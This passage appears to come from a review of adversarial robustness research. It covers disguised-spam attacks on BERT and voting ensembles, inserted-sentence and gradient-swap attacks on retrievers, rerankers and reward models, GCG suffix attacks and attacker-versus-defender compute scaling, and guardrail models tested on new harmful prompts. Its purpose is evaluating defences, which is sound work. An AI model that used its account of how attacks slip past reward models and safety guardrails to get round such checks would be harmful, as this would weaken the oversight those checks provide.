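For the held-out test, the researchers retrained this BERT on spam disguised in just two ways, with inserted letters and with invisible characters. They compared it with a BERT trained on the full range of attacks. The table shows the percentage of disguised spam that each version caught:

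| Attack | Undefended | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (in training) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (in training) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 | −4.1 |
| Spaces inside words | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Similar symbols | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Swapped words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
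| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Changed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

On the five held-out attacks that make visible edits, the gap was at most 2.3 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely between similar edits. The figures fit that conclusion, but the undefended BERT already caught at least 94 per cent of these messages, so there was little to gain. A more convincing test would use an attack that the undefended model often misses.

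Look-alike letters did help many messages evade BERT. Training on the other two attacks nearly doubled the share of these messages that BERT caught, but a fifth still got through. Salman and colleagues argue that the defence transfers poorly to this attack because it is the only held-out one that replaces Latin letters with characters from another script. A reader sees the same word, but the computer receives different character codes, so BERT can't match it to the word it knows. The attack is easy to resist once it is in the training set, as the 99.5 per cent shows. A defender who knows of an attack this simple to generate should therefore train on it.

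The study has some weaknesses, though they are unlikely to explain a gap of 19.8 points. The test is static, because every model received the same prepared messages. The paper describes a sample of 300 spam messages, but some of the printed percentages, such as 99.5, are impossible with 300. It also gives two different sources for the fully trained model's examples, one of which is the test set. If the examples did come from the test set, the "trained on all" column may be too high.

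*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on four families of attack cut the success rate of held-out sentence-based attacks from 33.4 to 3.4 per cent, but the rate for a group of Unicode attacks and what the paper calls floods fell only from 25.4 to 20.2 per cent. Training on just one of the four families cut the success rate of the held-out sentence-based attacks by the same 30 percentage points. Adding several attacks of one kind to the training data may therefore help less than adding a single attack of a new kind.

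#### Minority, majority and consensus voting

Salman and colleagues also combined detectors by voting. Under their minority rule, one vote for spam is enough to flag a message. The majority rule needs more than half the detectors, and the consensus rule needs all of them. The hybrid ensemble contains fastText (a simple classifier based on pieces of words), an LSTM and the BERT trained on two attacks. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of spam caught, and the last shows the percentage of legitimate messages flagged:

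| Detectors and rule | Unaltered | Spaces | Invisible | Look-alikes | Legitimate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on two attacks | 99.7 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 79.7 | – |
| Hybrid three, minority | 99.7 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 88.6 | 2.9 |
| Hybrid three, majority | 99.2 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 48.6 | – |
| Hybrid three, consensus | 92.3 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 20.6 | – |
| Own best three, minority | 99.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 83.4 | 2.9 |
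| All seven own models, minority | 99.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 11.4 |
| Best three downloaded, minority | 98.2 | 74.5 | 93.9 | 45.2 | 0.8 |
| Best seven downloaded, minority | 100.0 | 94.9 | 99.7 | 83.4 | 13.9 |

Minority voting added 8.9 points to the retrained BERT's score on look-alike letters. Majority voting reduced it by 31.1 points, because the two weaker detectors could outvote BERT. Minority voting suits spam because spammers only want spam to pass as legitimate, and to achieve that they must fool every detector. It would not work for film reviews, where an attacker may want to change the label in either direction.

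Part of the gain may come from detectors that treat anything unreadable as spam. The LSTM, which had no adversarial training, caught between 72.2 and 72.4 per cent of the spam under each of the three hard-to-see attacks. Such similar scores suggest that it failed to recognise most of the words each time and gave a default answer. If so, it might also flag legitimate messages that contain unusual characters. Salman and colleagues disguised only spam, so their results can't show whether it does.

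The extra false positives matter more when spam is rare. If 500 of 10,000 messages were spam, the BERT trained on all the attacks would, at its measured error rates, flag 493 spam messages and 78 legitimate ones. The hybrid ensemble with minority voting would flag 497 spam messages and 279 legitimate ones, and all seven of the researchers' own models would flag 499 and 1,079. Compared with BERT, the hybrid would catch four more ordinary spam messages but block about 200 more legitimate ones, which is worthwhile only if disguises that BERT wasn't trained on are common.

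The figure for the seven models also looks wrong. Under minority voting, an ensemble can't flag more legitimate messages than its members flag in total. The seven models' false-positive rates add up to 6.4 per cent, but the ensemble's reported rate is 11.4 per cent, so the two sets of figures must come from different messages or settings.

The downloaded models' false positive rates are consistent with one another, and one model causes most of the false positives. It flags 13.0 per cent of legitimate messages, while the other six models' rates add up to at most 2.5 per cent. Someone building such an ensemble should check each model's false positives before adding it.

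Salman and colleagues recommend majority voting, consensus voting or the smallest minority ensemble for one-time passwords and bank messages. They give no false-positive table for majority or consensus voting, and both did badly under attack. Their single BERT trained on all the attacks looks better for this purpose, because it flagged 0.8 per cent of legitimate messages as spam and caught at least 94.6 per cent of the spam under every attack.

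### Word swaps and inserted sentences

Training on smaller edits may also not cover attacks that insert sentences. Tamber and colleagues tested such attacks on three kinds of model that score texts instead of classifying them. A retriever turns a search query and each stored passage into vectors and finds the passages closest to the query. A reranker reads the query together with each retrieved passage and puts the passages in a better order. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, usually to guide the chatbot's training.

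To test small edits, they altered an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer until it outranked the good ones. To test insertion, they added an unrelated sentence to a good text and counted a success if its score rose at all. The table gives the success rate of inserted sentences after different kinds of training:

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 |
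| Random letter and word edits | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 |
| Token swaps chosen by gradient | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| All four combined | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Training against edits and swaps barely changed the success of inserted sentences, and made them slightly more successful against the reranker. Training on inserted text made the reranker easier to fool with gradient-chosen swaps (52 edits on average, down from 62) but made the reward model harder to fool (142, up from 94).

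The combined training nearly matched the specialised training against insertion and also helped against swaps. Gradient-chosen swaps fooled the normally trained reward model 95.3 per cent of the time and the one with combined training 64.7 per cent. The combined training was weak against swaps proposed by a masked language model, which still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time but needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Ordinary performance changed little, rising by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker and falling by 0.4 for the reward model.

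This is good evidence that classifiers could have the same blind spot, because the models were built on BERT, Qwen and Llama, which are also used for classifiers, and the training methods were similar. A spammer can easily pad a message with harmless sentences. But the success rates don't apply to classifiers. A small rise in score counts as a success here, while a classifier's label changes only if the score crosses a threshold. An inserted sentence can also change the correct label of a film review, whereas an irrelevant sentence never makes a passage more relevant. Tests of classifiers should therefore include inserted text among the held-out attacks, and combined training is worth trying if those attacks succeed.

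### Raising the attacker's budget

A defence can remove adversarial examples or merely make them harder to find. A test with one budget can't distinguish the two. In this invented case, the figures are accuracy under attack:

| Queries allowed per text | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 40 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 12 | 44 |

At 100 queries, A looks much better than B. At 10,000, A is almost as weak as the undefended model, so it only delayed the attacker. B's accuracy levels off, which suggests that many of the remaining texts have no adversarial example within the attack's limits. But a curve can also level off because the search has no candidates left to try. Running a different search under the same limits is one way to check.

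A greedy attack such as TextFooler rarely reaches the query cap, so the extra effort has to go into a wider search, such as one that keeps the best 16 partly edited texts at each step instead of one. The limits on similarity and changed words should stay the same. A tester who also loosens them can't tell whether accuracy fell because of the extra effort or because of worse edits.

One run may be enough to produce the whole curve. If the attack's steps don't depend on its budget, the tester can run it with the largest budget, record the number of queries at which each label flips, and count how many flips occurred within each smaller limit.

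Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever trained heavily against letter and word edits, and its advantage over the undefended retriever looked much larger when the attack had a smaller search budget. Their main test kept 16 texts at each step, tried 16 edits of each and continued for up to 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 candidates. The smaller test allowed about 8,000. Even when nearly every attack eventually succeeds, a defence can still increase the number of edits needed. Moderate training of this kind left the success rate at 94.8 per cent, compared with 99.7 without it, but raised the average number of edits from 63 to 161.

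### Model size and computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size and the amount of computation used by the attacker and the defender. They turned two families of language model, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The tasks included classifying spam and IMDB reviews, and judging which of two chatbot answers was less harmful. Most attacks appended tokens to the text. The main attack was GCG, the gradient-guided suffix attack that He and colleagues used to test latent adversarial training.

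#### Size alone

Larger models were often but not always more robust. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the task of choosing the longer of two words. With Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on IMDB and on judging harmfulness, but not on spam.

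Tamber and colleagues also found that robustness did not increase steadily with size in three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased. A large classifier therefore needs its own attack test.

#### Reading the attack curves

Howe and colleagues plotted the attack success rate against computation, using a scale on which many of the curves are close to straight lines. A straight line on that scale means

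ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b are the line's slope and height. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 0.02, and the attacker then spends 16 times as much. If a is 1, the odds rise 16-fold and the success rate becomes 25 per cent. If a is 0.5, they rise fourfold and the rate becomes 7.5 per cent. A defence can help by lowering the line or by making it less steep, and flattening matters more against an attacker with a large budget.

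In Howe and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose smoothly with computation, both before and after adversarial training, with no sign of a budget beyond which the models were safe. They ran GCG for up to 128 rounds against their adversarially trained models, whereas He and colleagues ran it for ten rounds to test latent adversarial training.

#### What larger models learn

In each round of adversarial training, the program attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. It also strengthened the attack over time, because a fixed attack soon stopped finding mistakes. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. More rounds reduced it to below 5 per cent for models of every size.

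Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each adversarial example. But making each example and training on it takes more computation with a larger model, so the smaller models needed less computation in total to reach a given level of robustness.

Howe and colleagues also tested models on attacks left out of training. Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. They then moved the GCG tokens from the end of the text to a point 90 per cent of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected, though this test used only one seed. The attack's method was the same in all three positions, so a tester should also vary where an attack makes its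 edits.

#### When both sides spend more

The main figure in the paper shows how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time, after different amounts of adversarial training on the spam task. Both axes are logarithmic, so a line with slope s means

attack computation needed = c · (training computation)^s

where c is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the training computation also doubles what the attacker needs. All the slopes in the figure are below 1.

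Suppose the slope is 0.5 (an invented figure) and that, after 1,000 units of training, the attacker needs 10 units per text to succeed 2 per cent of the time. If the defender raises training to 4,000 units, the attacker needs 10 × 4^0.5 = 20. If the attacker also quadruples their effort, they use 40 units, twice what is needed, so the success rate rises above 2 per cent. The attacker gains each time both sides increase their effort by the same factor. Howe and colleagues found slopes even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

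The slope doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more effort in total, because the defender trains the model once but the attacker must repeat the work for every text. In the example, the defender's extra 3,000 units add 10 units to each attack, so the attacker's added effort equals the defender's after 300 attacks. A spammer who sends one message to a million people needs only one successful text, but someone who must disguise a million different comments would need far more effort.

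Larger models also moved the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues beyond the model sizes they tested, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. They also note that their adversarial training used GCG, which needs more computation than latent-space methods, so a more efficient training method might change the slopes. GCG also needs access to the model, which a spammer may not have.

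### Guardrail models and new prompts

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar texts can have causes other than poor robustness. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that decide whether a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. The test used about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table shows accuracy for six of the models:

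| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 |

Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts (contamination), but says the results can't prove it. The new prompts were not edited versions of the public ones, so the drop does not measure robustness to adversarial examples, which are made by altering inputs that the model had labelled correctly.

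The two sets also contain different proportions of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were, so a program that flagged everything would score 93 per cent on the new set. This difference most affects the scores of models that rarely flag anything. LlamaGuard-3-8B correctly allowed 97.3 per cent of all harmless prompts but flagged only 21.8 per cent of the harmful ones. Young's totals imply that it flagged roughly 21 or 22 per cent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 per cent of the harmful new ones. The different proportions could therefore account for its whole 26-point drop.

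The mixture can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B. The same calculation suggests that it caught about 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 per cent of the new ones. But the new prompts also differ in style and subject. Many present a request as business or research, and some are not obviously harmful. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a model trained to detect dangerous requests might reasonably not flag the refund request.

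A classifier can be less accurate on unseen texts from a new source than on unseen texts from the sources it was trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, then tested them on unseen prompts from the training datasets and on whole datasets, each left out of training in turn. The first test overstated performance on unfamiliar data by more than 8 percentage points, because the classifiers had learned patterns specific to each dataset. This gap is much smaller than Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, but the new prompts in Young's test may also have differed more from the public ones.

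A tester can separate these causes by collecting new prompts from the same source as the public ones, written after the model's training ended, and then attacking both sets. In this invented example, the figures are accuracy:

| Prompts | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 91 | 61 |
| New, same source | 83 | 53 |

The 8-point drop between the rows points to contamination, since the prompts in both rows have the same source and style. The 30-point drop between the columns reflects a lack of robustness. A third row with prompts from a different source would show the effect of unfamiliar prompts. All the rows need the same proportion of harmless prompts, and the tester should report errors on harmful and harmless prompts separately.
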